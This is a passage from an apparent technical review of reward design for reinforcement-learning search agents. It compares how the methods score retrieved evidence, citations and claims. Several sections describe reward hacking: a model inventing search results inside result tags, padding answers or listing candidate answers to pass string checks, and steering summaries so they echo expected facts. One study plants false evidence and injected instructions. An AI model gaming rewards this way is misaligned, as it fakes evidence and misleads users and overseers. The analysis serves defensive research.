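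Later designs remove the incentive in different ways. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the reward for the final answer by a factor below 1 for each self-assessment after the first. Its assessment reward is large for correcting a wrong answer, slightly negative for an assessment that changes nothing, and strongly negative for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

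*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) scores how much useful information the agent holds after each step and rewards only the change in that score, so a search that adds nothing new gets no reward. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends on the first and last scores and not on the number of steps.

### Documents that lead to the answer without containing it

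The reranker compares each result with the final answer, so it can misjudge documents that a multi-step question needs only for an intermediate step. In the Curious example, the agent needs the perfume article to learn the singer's name, but the article has little to do with "McComb, Mississippi", so the reranker may well label it useless. An agent that correctly calls this *bridge document* useful would then lose 0.6.

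For Li and colleagues, a No can in effect mean that the agent hasn't found the answer yet. One of their printed rollouts involves the birth date of Loren Bouchard, creator of the show *Saddle Rash*. The first search gave Bouchard's name but no date. Search-R1 stopped there and answered "1985", which appeared nowhere in its evidence. ReSeek gave a No, then used the name to search for the date and found it. Li and colleagues call the No correct because the agent did not yet have the answer.

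This works for that question because a No forces another search, which is what a bridge document requires. But it fits poorly with the rest of the design, so a verdict on a bridge document has no consistent meaning. The paper's introduction describes the same result as useful but insufficient, which the prompt treats as a Yes followed by a new search. If the filter had removed the rejected result, as the formula specifies, Bouchard's name would have been lost too, unless the agent had already copied it into its own reasoning. In another printed rollout, the agent uses the judge action to confirm a bridge, the name of a gunman, before searching for the year he died.

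The ablation doesn't support the simple explanation that mislabelled bridge documents caused the losses on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If they had, the reverse asymmetry should have done better there, because its penalty for accepting a document that the reranker has wrongly labelled useless is only 0.3, but it scored lower, at 0.275 against 0.298.

By the same reasoning, part of ReSeek's overall gain may come simply from searching longer. A higher threshold for a Yes produces more Nos, and each No requires another search. The extra searches could help because Yang and colleagues found that agents trained on outcome rewards stop searching too soon. Li and colleagues report only accuracy in their ablation, so it can't separate this explanation from the earlier one. Requiring a minimum number of searches under all three settings would separate them.

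### Cheap acceptance in SEEDS

*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) moves the decision earlier. Its agent first sees the title and a short matching excerpt for each search result, then chooses which documents to open. Only those enter its context in full. It can open the second and fifth results and skip the rest, whereas ReSeek would have to accept or reject the whole set.

Most of the experiments use untrained models with a prompt, but Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent. They fine-tuned it on 900 example rollouts and then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

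- A correct final answer earns 1.
- Opening a useful document for the first time earns 0.15.
- Opening a useless document costs 0.05.
- Leaving a useful document unopened, when its preview was visible, costs 0.15, but only if the final answer is wrong.
- The last three items together can't add or subtract more than 0.6.

For HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues label documents using the dataset's annotated list of articles needed for each question. Bridge documents therefore earn credit even if they omit the answer, while a document that contains the answer but isn't on the list counts as neutral. Natural Questions has no such list in their set-up, so a document counts as useful if it contains the answer string. They acknowledge that these string-based labels can miss bridge passages and can credit passages that mention the answer in an unrelated context.

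The threshold is far lower than ReSeek's. Ignoring neutral documents, the agent increases its expected reward by opening a document when the chance that it is useful exceeds 0.05/0.20, or 25%, if the final answer will be right either way. If the answer will be wrong either way, the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. These thresholds are also calculated from the published values. Rejecting a useless document gives no reward, so the agent can't build up reward by searching badly and rejecting what it finds.

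Training had roughly the effect expected from these numbers. At the start, the agent opened 32% of the useful documents it could see on Natural Questions and 42% on HotpotQA, and it read 1.30 documents per question. Around the hundredth update, the rates had reached 74% and 81%, and the agent was reading 2.34 documents per question. By the end, the rates were 74% and 88%, and it was reading slightly less, at 2.12 documents per question.

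The share of opened documents labeled useful rose from 32% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 46% on HotpotQA. More than half of the documents the agent opened were therefore still labeled useless, which is unsurprising when the penalty for a mistake is a third of the reward for a success. These figures come from training questions, not held-out ones.

Average exact match rose from 37.1% to 39.3%. The gain was especially large on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where ReSeek had fallen behind, although results on other datasets were mixed. Crediting bridge documents may have helped, but Liu and colleagues changed too many things at once for the comparison to show whether it did.

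*Harness-1* (2026) goes further in the same direction. Its agent collects evidence for later use, and its reward weights finding relevant documents four times as heavily as avoiding irrelevant ones.

### No penalty for a wrong verdict

*Eval-RAR* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalties. After each search, the agent writes a short free-text evaluation, either identifying the passage that supports an answer or stating what information is missing. A rollout with a correct final answer receives a reward of 1. A rollout with a wrong final answer receives 0.1 if the reference answer appears somewhere in the evaluations, and 0 otherwise.

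Yu and colleagues tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models. With the evaluation step but without the extra reward, the base model averaged 0.360 on seven datasets and the instruction-tuned model averaged 0.353. With the reward, the averages were 0.413 and 0.404. The base model also went from about 1.1 searches per question to more than 2.2 during training.

ReSeek's 3-billion-parameter model averages 0.348 on the seven datasets that Yu and colleagues also used, which exclude FictionalHot. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained differently and report different scores for an instruction-tuned Search-R1 (0.325 and 0.336). Still, gains of ReSeek's size are possible without a large penalty for false acceptance.

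GRPO can make the 0.1 bonus as influential as a correct answer. Suppose all four rollouts for a question fail, but one mentions the right answer in its evaluation. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the first rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only correct answer in the group. The bonus therefore gives the model something to learn from on questions where exact match alone would produce no update.

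The 0.1 reward can't encourage pointless searching as ReSeek's can, because a rollout receives it at most once and never on top of the reward for a correct answer. However, the check covers only the evaluation text, so an agent could earn the reward by recalling the answer from memory or listing several candidates. Song and colleagues' agent exploited a similar string check by padding its answers. *Eval-RAR* shows that rewarding an agent for noticing the answer can raise accuracy, but it provides little evidence that the agent noticed the answer in a document.

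### A heavy penalty on contaminated results

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, used a very large penalty to try to teach a model to refuse bad evidence, with little success. They mixed sound evidence with planted text, such as a wrong summary, outdated information or an instruction aimed at the model. The model had to call a search tool, but the tool returned the same passages whatever the query, so the results apply to a model reading fixed passages, not to an agent that searches.

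An answer that adopted any planted content scored −1, even if it was otherwise correct. A correct answer that adopted none of it scored +1, and a wrong answer or an excessive refusal scored 0. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with a phrase-matching grader and once with another language model as the grader, then tested both versions on 325 new questions.

| | Before training | Phrase-matching grader | Language-model grader |
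|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clean | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Adopted planted content | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Correct, whether or not clean | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Followed a planted instruction | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

None of the changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Chen and colleagues trained each version only once. The heavy penalty did no visible harm. The model trained with the language-model grader scored the same as before on ordinary HotpotQA questions, and excessive refusals stayed at or below about 1% under both graders.

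The adoption rates may be somewhat too high. The grader searched both the model's reasoning and its final answer, and counted a planted phrase as a failure unless a word such as "not" or "false" appeared nearby. A model that quoted a false claim to examine it could therefore fail.

The training method was a variant of GRPO, which may also explain part of the weak result. If the model adopts the planted text in all eight attempts at a question, every attempt scores −1 and the group produces no update, and a penalty of −10 would not change that. The model would first need some attempts that avoid the planted text, perhaps from example answers or from questions with more obvious contamination.

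### Choosing the direction and the size

Which error to penalise more should depend on what the agent does after accepting a document. In ReSeek, a Yes judgement permits the agent to answer, so it makes sense to penalise false acceptance more: it can lead straight to an unsupported answer, while a false rejection usually leads to one more search. In SEEDS, accepting a document only means reading it, and the agent can still ignore what it reads. False rejection should carry the larger penalty there, because the agent may not get another chance to read a document it rejects. An agent that decides both when to read and when to answer could use a low threshold for reading and a higher one for answering.

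The size should reflect how much harm each error does. Let $L_a$ be the average harm from a false acceptance and $L_r$ the average harm from a false rejection. With the same payment for every right verdict, the agent's threshold is in the right place when

$$\frac{m+a}{m+r} = \frac{L_a}{L_r}$$

Under ReSeek's values, a false acceptance counts as 1.5 times as harmful as a false rejection, although its penalty is twice as large. A designer could estimate the real ratio on a development set by forcing the verdict each way and counting the unsupported or wrong answers that follow. If forced false acceptances made 30% of answers unsupported or wrong and forced false rejections made 10% so, the ratio would be 3. With the reward for a correct verdict and the false-rejection penalty both at 0.3, the false-acceptance penalty should then be 1.5.

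The right ratio between the penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a document probably varies within a rollout, so a single pair of penalties can only fit the average case. Rejecting a useful document on the first turn does little harm if the agent can find it again, but on the last turn the agent has no chance to search for it.

Rewarding correct rejections lets an agent earn reward from useless searches. If ReSeek removed this reward and kept its other values, the acceptance threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Raising the false-acceptance penalty from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the threshold back to 0.6.

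Errors in the labels limit what tuning these penalties can achieve. If a reranker labels a quarter of the useful documents useless, and the agent can't predict which ones, then under ReSeek's values the agent should accept a document only when it is at least 80% sure that the document is useful. If the reranker mislabels more than 40% of the useful documents, accepting is never the better choice, even when the agent is certain. A designer should therefore check the labels against documents that people have marked as necessary, including bridge documents, before raising the penalty for false acceptance.

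## Giving credit only for evidence the search returned

A reward for evidence must be computed from text, and the agent writes much of the text in a rollout. If the reward is based on the agent's own account of what it found, the agent can raise its score by improving the account instead of the search.

### Invented search results

In the crudest version of this, which Song and colleagues found while training R1-Searcher, the model invented a search result by writing both the search-result tags and the "retrieved" text between them. They don't report how often this happened.

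An outcome reward does nothing to discourage this, since a correct answer earns as much from an invented document as from a real one.

Song and colleagues stopped the model from inventing documents by extending their formatting penalty of 2 to any rollout that contains documents no search returned. The reward for the answer is at most 1, so even a perfect answer based on an invented document scores −1, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

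If the reward program only checks that a rollout contains a query, an agent can search once, then invent a second result and get credit for it. It is safer to accept evidence only from the log of what the search engine returned. Text that the agent wrote then can't count as evidence, whatever tags surround it.

The training software should use the same log to determine which text to exclude from the loss. Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues both exclude search results. If the software identifies search results by their tags, it will also exclude any result the model invented and wrote inside those tags, so the penalty will not apply to the invented words.

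### EchoSpec's evidence gate

EchoSpec, whose tests with deleted and copied evidence appeared earlier, is also a training method. Its reward depends on whether the search tool returned the question's primary passage during the rollout. Yang and colleagues set these values:

- A correct answer earns 1 if the search returned the primary passage.
- A correct answer earns 0.25 if it did not.
- A wrong answer costs 0.1.
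- Abstaining earns 0 if the corpus contains the evidence, and 1 if Yang and colleagues have deleted it.

The evidence gate accounts for the difference between 1 and 0.25. The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving key passages, whatever it does afterwards. The bonus is 0.30 for the primary passage, plus up to 0.15 for the bridge articles that lead to it, in proportion to how many the search returned. In the Curious example, an agent gets 0.15 for retrieving only the perfume article, which is the bridge, and 0.45 if it also retrieves the Spears article.

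A bonus like this might seem likely to push the agent towards answering, but it doesn't, because the agent gets it either way. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's answer is correct, $g$ the reward for a correct answer (1 or 0.25), $\lambda$ the penalty for a wrong one, and $B$ the bonus for the passages retrieved so far. The expected rewards are

$$\text{answer: } pg - (1-p)\lambda + B \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } B$$

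Subtracting one from the other removes $B$, so answering pays more when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{g+\lambda}$$

If the agent received the 0.45 only when it answered, even a certainly wrong answer would earn 0.35, and abstaining would earn nothing.

The gate changes when the agent should answer rather than abstain. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent should answer if it has the primary passage and is more than 9% sure, but without the passage it needs to be more than 29% sure. Missing evidence therefore makes abstaining or searching again more attractive.

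The proof compares answering and abstaining after the same search results, but training compares rollouts with different results. On the Curious question, an agent that finds both articles and then abstains earns 0.45, while an agent that answers correctly from memory earns 0.25. Training would favour the abstention if both rollouts were in the same group. There is no sign that this caused trouble in practice. When Yang and colleagues removed the bonus, the agent abstained on 40.7% of the deleted-evidence questions, compared with 39.6% in the matching run that kept it.

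### Training results with repeated claims

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, and untrained agents rarely search past a page of copies. Yang and colleagues therefore first generated example rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter model, giving it a hint that listed the articles leading to each answer. The model couldn't search for an article named only in the hint until a retrieved passage had mentioned it. They kept only rollouts that found the primary passage and answered correctly, or that abstained after at least three searches when the passage was missing. They then deleted the hints and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,582 of these rollouts.

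They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In some training corpora they planted true or false copies of the answer, and in others they edited or deleted the primary passage.

Before training, eight false copies overturned 58.8% of the model's correct answers, and it reached the primary passage in 7.1% of runs. Training on exact match changed these figures to 67.7% and 15.9%. The EchoSpec results were better on both measures:

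| Version | Answers overturned, eight false copies | Reached primary passage, eight false copies | Reached primary passage, eight true copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example rollouts only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Full EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 31.3% |
| Without the gate | 31.1% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Without the bonus | 29.1% | 26.2% | 30.1% |

Removing the gate made little difference with false copies, as the reward values would suggest. An agent that repeats a false copy answers incorrectly and loses 0.1, so the gate never applies. An agent that repeats a true copy answers correctly, and only the gate gives it a reason to look for the primary passage. With true copies, removing the gate reduced the share of runs in which the agent reached that passage from 31.3% to 26.3%.

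That comparison is between one run without the gate and the average of three runs with it. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the true-copy figure varies between runs, but the false-copy figure varied by about 1.5 points, so a difference of 5 points is probably real. The difference is also relevant to ordinary training, where most repeated claims are true.

The example rollouts mattered much more than the gate or the bonus. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced its own examples, false copies overturned 51.5% of correct answers after the full training. The bonus was more useful in this weaker setting, since removing it raised that share to 56.0%.

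Even the full version missed the primary passage in about three-quarters of runs with eight false copies, and its accuracy there was 16.7%. False copies overturned 19.0% of its answers on the test set written by the same model as the training copies, and 38.8% on the set written by a different model. The agent found the primary passage at similar rates in both sets (27.7% and 24.0%). Most of the gap came from runs that missed the passage, in which the agent was better at rejecting copies written in a familiar style.

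On the seven ordinary question-answering datasets, average exact match was 34.9%, a little below the 36.5% from exact-match training.

An evidence gate requires someone to identify the right passage in advance. If the agent finds a different page that supports the answer equally well, it still gets 0.25. The gate also checks only that the search returned the passage, so the agent can ignore it, answer from memory and receive full credit.

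### Scoring the agent's own evidence notes

Many training questions have no annotated passage. Two methods work without one by asking the agent to write down its evidence and scoring what it writes.

In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the agent list the key facts after it finishes searching. A small frozen model (Llama-3.2-3B in the main experiments) then tries to answer the question from that list alone. The agent's reward is the word overlap between its own answer and the reference, plus the same overlap for the small model's answer, plus small amounts for formatting. They chose a small model so that its knowledge would influence the score less.

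*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a short evidence note after every search. If the final answer scores zero but the reference answer appears in the notes, the agent gets a reward of 0.2. This closely resembles the 0.1 bonus in *Eval-RAR*.

Both groups tested what the reward adds and found a similar pattern. Each average below covers seven datasets. The columns use different scores and model sizes, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

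| Version | R-Search, 7 billion parameters (word overlap) | SIGHT, 3 billion parameters (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a reward | 58.6 | 37.3 |
| Notes without a reward | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| No notes | 57.2 | 36.9 |

Asking for notes without rewarding them made both agents worse. Rewarding the notes more than made up for the loss, but the net gain over an agent that writes no notes was only 1.4 points for R-Search and 0.4 for SIGHT.

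Neither reward compares the notes with the search results. An R-Search agent can list Spears's birthplace from memory, and the small model will answer correctly. R-Search gives 0.2 for a properly formatted list only if the agent has searched, but one useless query meets that condition. A SIGHT agent can exploit its reward by listing several candidate answers in its notes, as can be done in the evaluations in *Eval-RAR*. These weaknesses follow from the formulas, and neither paper reports checking for them. They would be consistent, though, with Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, in which R-Search's citations were no more faithful than its base model's.

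SIGHT computes one signal from the real search results. During training, it measures how much each result raises the model's probability of the reference answer. Zhong and colleagues use this signal to decide where to start extra rollouts and when to insert hints, but they don't include it in the reward.

### Three correct answers under three rewards

Suppose three rollouts all answer "McComb, Mississippi" to the Curious question. The first retrieves the perfume and Spears articles and lists the relevant facts from them as evidence. The second answers from memory without searching and leaves its evidence list empty. The third also doesn't search, but it writes a fake search result about Spears's birthplace and copies the fact into its evidence list.

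The table shows their rewards, with the GRPO advantages in brackets. The gate gives a reward of 1 or 0.25, as in EchoSpec. The evidence-text reward gives 1 for a correct answer and another 1 if a second model can answer from the list, as in R-Search. For simplicity, we leave out bonuses and formatting rewards and assume that the second model can't answer from an empty list.

| Source of the answer | Exact match | Evidence gate | Evidence-text reward |
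|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved articles | 1 (0) | 1 (+1.41) | 2 (+0.71) |
| Memory | 1 (0) | 0.25 (−0.71) | 1 (−1.41) |
| Invented document | 1 (0) | 0.25 (−0.71) | 2 (+0.71) |

Exact match can't separate the three, so the group produces no update. The evidence-text reward does separate them, but it encourages the invention as strongly as the real search and discourages the model that made nothing up. SIGHT's evidence reward would add nothing here, because it applies only when the final answer scores zero. (SIGHT separately pays 0.1 for searching, which would favour the first rollout slightly.)

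The gate gives the answer based on a real search the highest score, but it gives 0.25 to both the answer from memory and the one based on an invented document. Adding Song and colleagues' penalty of 2 would lower the invented-document answer to −1.75 and leave the memory answer at 0.25. A designer who considers fabrication worse than an unsourced answer needs both the gate and the penalty.

### Potential-based shaping

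The gate gives a whole rollout a single score, so it still reinforces the pointless third search in the Curious example as much as the two useful ones. Rewarding each useful search separately would help, but the agent might then learn to collect rewards for searching instead of answering the question.

Potential-based shaping is a way to avoid this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that scores how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

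$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. In tasks that end, such as answering a question, the potential must be zero once the task is over.

The proof works because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose the potential is 0.3 for each needed article in the agent's context, with no discount. Finding the perfume article adds 0.3 to the reward, and so does finding the Spears article. The search for McComb adds nothing. Answering ends the rollout and resets the potential to zero, which subtracts 0.6. The shaping rewards sum to zero here, as they would for any other sequence of searches, so the agent can't gain shaping reward overall by collecting articles. The shaping only gives the training algorithm earlier information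 about which steps were useful.

Ordinary GRPO can't use that information because it reduces each rollout to a single total, and the shaping adds zero to every total. The shaping helps only if the training method assigns separate advantages to different steps. EchoSpec's bonus works with a single total because it isn't potential-based. The agent keeps the 0.45 at the end, so the bonus can change how it searches.

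### Estimating which facts are useful

FactAgent, the agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, estimates its potential from the rollouts themselves. After a search, it can record facts in a list called the fact store. It sees only the question, the fact store and the latest search result, so it has to record anything it will need later.

The software groups facts that mean the same thing and checks how often rollouts containing each fact succeed. If $N$ rollouts in the group recorded a fact and $S$ of those answered correctly, the fact's utility is

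$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - (\text{success rate of the whole group})$$

The 0.5 and the 1 keep a single lucky rollout from having too much influence. The potential is the tanh of the sum of the recorded facts' utilities, so it stays between −1 and 1.

Suppose two of four rollouts answer the Curious question correctly. Three rollouts, including both correct ones, record that Curious is a Spears perfume, so this fact's utility is 2.5/4 − 0.5, or 0.125. Only the two correct rollouts record Spears's birthplace, so that fact's utility is 2.5/3 − 0.5, or 0.333. Recording the perfume fact raises the potential from 0 to 0.12, and then recording the birthplace raises it to 0.43. The search that found the fact gets 20% of each increase, and the step that recorded it gets 80%. The training program multiplies these amounts by 0.5 and adds them to the ordinary advantage.

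The step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match over seven datasets from 40.5% to 51.2%, and its score on questions that need several steps from 31.4% to 45.8%. The share of reference facts that the agent recorded also rose during training, by nearly 40% relative to its starting value, while training on the outcome alone produced no clear increase.

The 1999 theorem doesn't cover the paper's shaping, although the paper describes it as preserving the best policy. The potential depends on how the other rollouts in the group turned out, so it isn't a fixed function of the state. It also doesn't return to zero at the end, and the step rewards enter the calculation after GRPO has normalised the outcome reward.

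The formula also gives every recorded fact a positive utility when every rollout fails, because the group's success rate is then zero. A fact that only one rollout recorded gets 0.25, while a fact that four recorded gets 0.1. On questions it can't answer, the agent therefore earns credit for recording almost anything, including something it made up.

FactAgent also gates its final reward, setting it to zero if the agent answers with an empty fact store, even if the answer is correct. The paper says this ensures that correct answers rest on explicit evidence. The rule does stop the agent from answering immediately from memory, but the agent writes the facts itself and needs to record only one. Comparing each fact with the search result it supposedly came from would make the rule much stronger.

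### Crediting the search that found each fact

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rewards steps using the text that the tools returned. The training questions are synthetic and concern facts on the live web. The process that generates each question also lists the claims needed to answer it. One question about an academic journal has seven such claims, including the year a film came out and the continents a concert tour visited.

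After each rollout, a language model reads the tool results and finds the earliest one that explicitly supports each required claim. Each claim carries an equal share of the credit, which goes to the step that produced that result. Later steps that find the same claim get nothing for it. If the Curious question had two required claims, the perfume search and the birthplace search would get 0.5 each, and the search for McComb would get zero. The method then compares each step with steps from other rollouts that had found the same claims up to that point, or a similar number of claims if there are too few exact matches.

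This raised average accuracy on five difficult search benchmarks by about 5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with ordinary GRPO. The smaller model also kept searching for longer, whereas under ordinary GRPO its number of tool calls dropped sharply during training.

Giving too much weight to finding evidence reduced the benefit. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, the smaller model scored 34.7% with no step credit, 45.9% with a weight of 0.5 and 37.2% with a weight of 1. Luo and colleagues suggest that an agent that focuses on gathering facts becomes worse at combining them.

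Their data also give a reason to avoid a very strict gate. In a sample of 320 training questions, the typical correct rollout found support for only 42% of the required claims, compared with 26% for the typical wrong one. Requiring support for every claim would withhold credit from many correct answers. Some of those answers probably relied on memory or a lucky guess, but others may have found a legitimate shortcut.

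An agent can't earn this credit by writing facts itself, because the grader reads tool results. The agent can still influence those results, though, because the tool that opens web pages returns a summary based on what the agent asks it to look for. If the agent names the expected fact in that request, the summary might repeat it even when the page doesn't support it. Luo and colleagues checked the grader by hand on 67 claims from ten rollouts, and 91% of its judgments about whether the retrieved text supported the claim were correct. Detecting unsupported summaries would require comparing them with the original pages.

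### Testing whether the evidence changed the answer

None of these rewards measures whether the agent used what it found. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking, for each correct answer, whether the model could have answered without searching and whether its answer would change if the retrieved text were removed.

They can answer both directly, by running the model with search disabled and by deleting the search results just before the final answer. Running these tests on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so they test a few hundred questions at a time, then train two small predictors to estimate the results for the other rollouts from the model's internal activations.

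Let $b$ be the estimated probability that the model can answer without searching, and $d$ the estimated probability that deleting the evidence would change its answer. The reward for a correct answer is

$$\text{after searching: } 1 + w_1\,d\,(1-b) - w_2\,c \qquad\qquad \text{without searching: } 1 + w_3\,b$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and the weights are positive. Suppose deleting the evidence would probably change the answer, with $d$ at 0.8. If the model almost certainly doesn't know the answer already ($b$ = 0.1), the search earns $0.72w_1$. If it almost certainly does ($b$ = 0.9), the search earns only $0.08w_1$, and answering directly becomes more attractive.

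The 3-billion-parameter version scored 45.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.2% for Search-R1, and made 2.1 searches per question instead of 3.3. The search penalty seems to help even with questions like the Curious one, which need two searches. Removing it lowered accuracy on the multi-step dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA from 36.8% to 33.8%.

The evidence that the agent relies more on its sources is weaker. Cheng and colleagues replaced the key fact in the retrieved text and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. Search-R1 did so in only 4.9% of cases, which left little room for improvement, and Search-G1 did so in 3.4%. Human reviewers found that the evidence supported 84.2% of the correct answers Search-G1 gave after searching. On a shared set of 600 questions, 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both correct and supported, about the same as the 35.5% for an agent that Cheng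 and colleagues trained with GPT-5 as the grader. But Search-G1 didn't need to call a large model to score every rollout.

The deletion test removes the search results but leaves the agent's reasoning in place, so it can miss an answer's dependence on those results. If the agent has already written "she was born in McComb" in its reasoning, it may still give that answer after the deletion, even though the answer came from the Spears article. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning as well, and the two versions of the test agreed in at least 93% of cases.

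The predictors also go out of date as the model changes. By the 150th training update, the original evidence predictor for the smaller model scored 0.589 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that Cheng and colleagues had kept retraining scored 0.878. Without retraining, the reward for using evidence would have become close to random.

Search-G1 is designed to give a reward of at least 1 for a correct answer from memory. This makes sense for an assistant that should avoid needless searches, but a service that has to show a source for every answer would need to remove that part of the reward.

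## Scoring the claims and citations in the answer

A service that has to show its sources needs to score the claims in its answers and the citations attached to them, because these are what readers see. The simplest check is whether each citation points to a document that the search returned. A stricter grader also checks whether the document supports the claim, whether any part of the question lacks cited evidence, and whether the sources are independent of each other. Stricter checks depend more on the grader's judgement, and an agent can gain more by misleading the grader.

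### Citations that exist and citations that support

A program can check that a citation exists by looking it up in the search log. Producing citations at all can be hard for an agent to learn. Zhao and colleagues, who audited the Yuanbao answers, gave Qwen3-4B 256 questions with retrieved documents, and only 12 of its answers contained a citation. In a second run with visible reasoning, the model stated an intention to cite in 74 cases but did so in only eight. If no rollout in a group cites anything, a citation reward is the same for all of them and has no effect on training. Fine-tuning first on example answers with citations avoids this problem.

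An answer can cite a real document for a claim the document doesn't make. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that recommends the right heart drug but justifies it with a 38% reduction in events, when the cited trial found 14%. A doctor who trusted that figure might monitor the patient less closely.

Their agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts, then writes a list of cited claims and an answer. During training, a small entailment model estimates the probability that each cited result entails the claim. A claim gets the score of its best citation, or 0 if it has none. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average. If even one claim falls short, it is −0.5. The total reward is

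$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty that goes from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight. The bracketed condition is the faithfulness gate, which withholds the reward for a correct answer if any claim fails.

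Suppose an agent makes two relevant searches. A correct answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns 1.625, and a wrong answer with equally good claims earns 0.625. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.075, no matter how many of its other claims are sound. The agent therefore earns more for a wrong answer with well-supported claims than for a correct answer with one unsupported claim, which is defensible in medicine but would be odd for a trivia assistant.

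| 7-billion-parameter agent | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example rollouts only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

The third column counts claims that have no citation or whose citations don't support them. The last column, which measures overlap with the claims physicians thought a good answer should contain, shows that the agent didn't get its low error rate by saying less.

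The outcome reward nearly doubled the medical agent's share of unsupported claims, although Khan and Bhuyan found no clear change in how Search-R1 and ReSearch cited sources. Their planting test used fixed passages, while the medical agent ran its own searches and then had to justify its answer. If an agent can already answer an exam question, an outcome reward gives it the same score whether or not its justification is right.

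### Covering every part of the question

The faithfulness gate checks only the claims the agent makes, so an agent could leave out the hardest part of a question and still pass. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question instead. Its citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) use a list of facts, called rubrics, that a complete solution has to establish.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-step statements, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. The Curious question would give two:

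1. Singer X is behind the fragrance Curious.
2. Singer X was born in place Y.

Y is the answer. After each rollout, a grader applies three criteria to each statement:

- The final response must name everything the placeholders stand for.
- The cited pages must support the statement once those names are filled in. The grader reads the parts of each page that the agent saw.
- The statement must connect to the agent's answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

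The score is the share of statements that meet all three conditions. Suppose the agent names Spears, cites only the perfume article and gives McComb as the birthplace from memory. The article supports the first statement but not the second. The first statement doesn't mention the birthplace, so without the second it has no connection to the answer, and the score is 0 instead of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues add this score to the outcome reward only when the answer is correct:

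$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\hat R_r$$

$R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat R_r$ is the rubric score divided by the best rubric score in the group. The reward is between 0.7 and 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a low rubric score therefore takes a much smaller penalty than under EchoSpec's evidence gate, which cuts the reward for an unsupported correct answer to 0.25.

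GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of rollouts, so even a small difference in rubric scores can affect training. If four rollouts are all correct, but two satisfy every rubric and two satisfy half, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85. The advantages are +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Exact match would give all four the same reward and produce no update. If one of the lower-scoring answers were wrong instead and received 0, the other's advantage would be about +0.33, so training would still encourage it. The rubrics therefore matter most on questions that the agent already gets right.

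The table compares this method with GRPO using only an outcome reward. The benchmarks consist of difficult research questions, and each figure is the percentage answered correctly.

| | 4 billion, outcome only | 4 billion, with CaRR | 30 billion, outcome only | 30 billion, with CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 14.7 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
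| xbench-DeepSearch | 41.3 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 41.1 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| Average | 28.7 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

In these tests, each agent could use 128,000 tokens of context, twice the limit in training. At the training limit, the average gains were smaller, at 5.1 and 2.6 points. With the longer limit, the agents trained on outcomes alone did slightly worse than they had before reinforcement learning, when they averaged 30.3 and 37.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. In their examples, the outcome-trained agent found an answer that fit the last few steps of a question and didn't check the other conditions, so being able to search longer helped it little.

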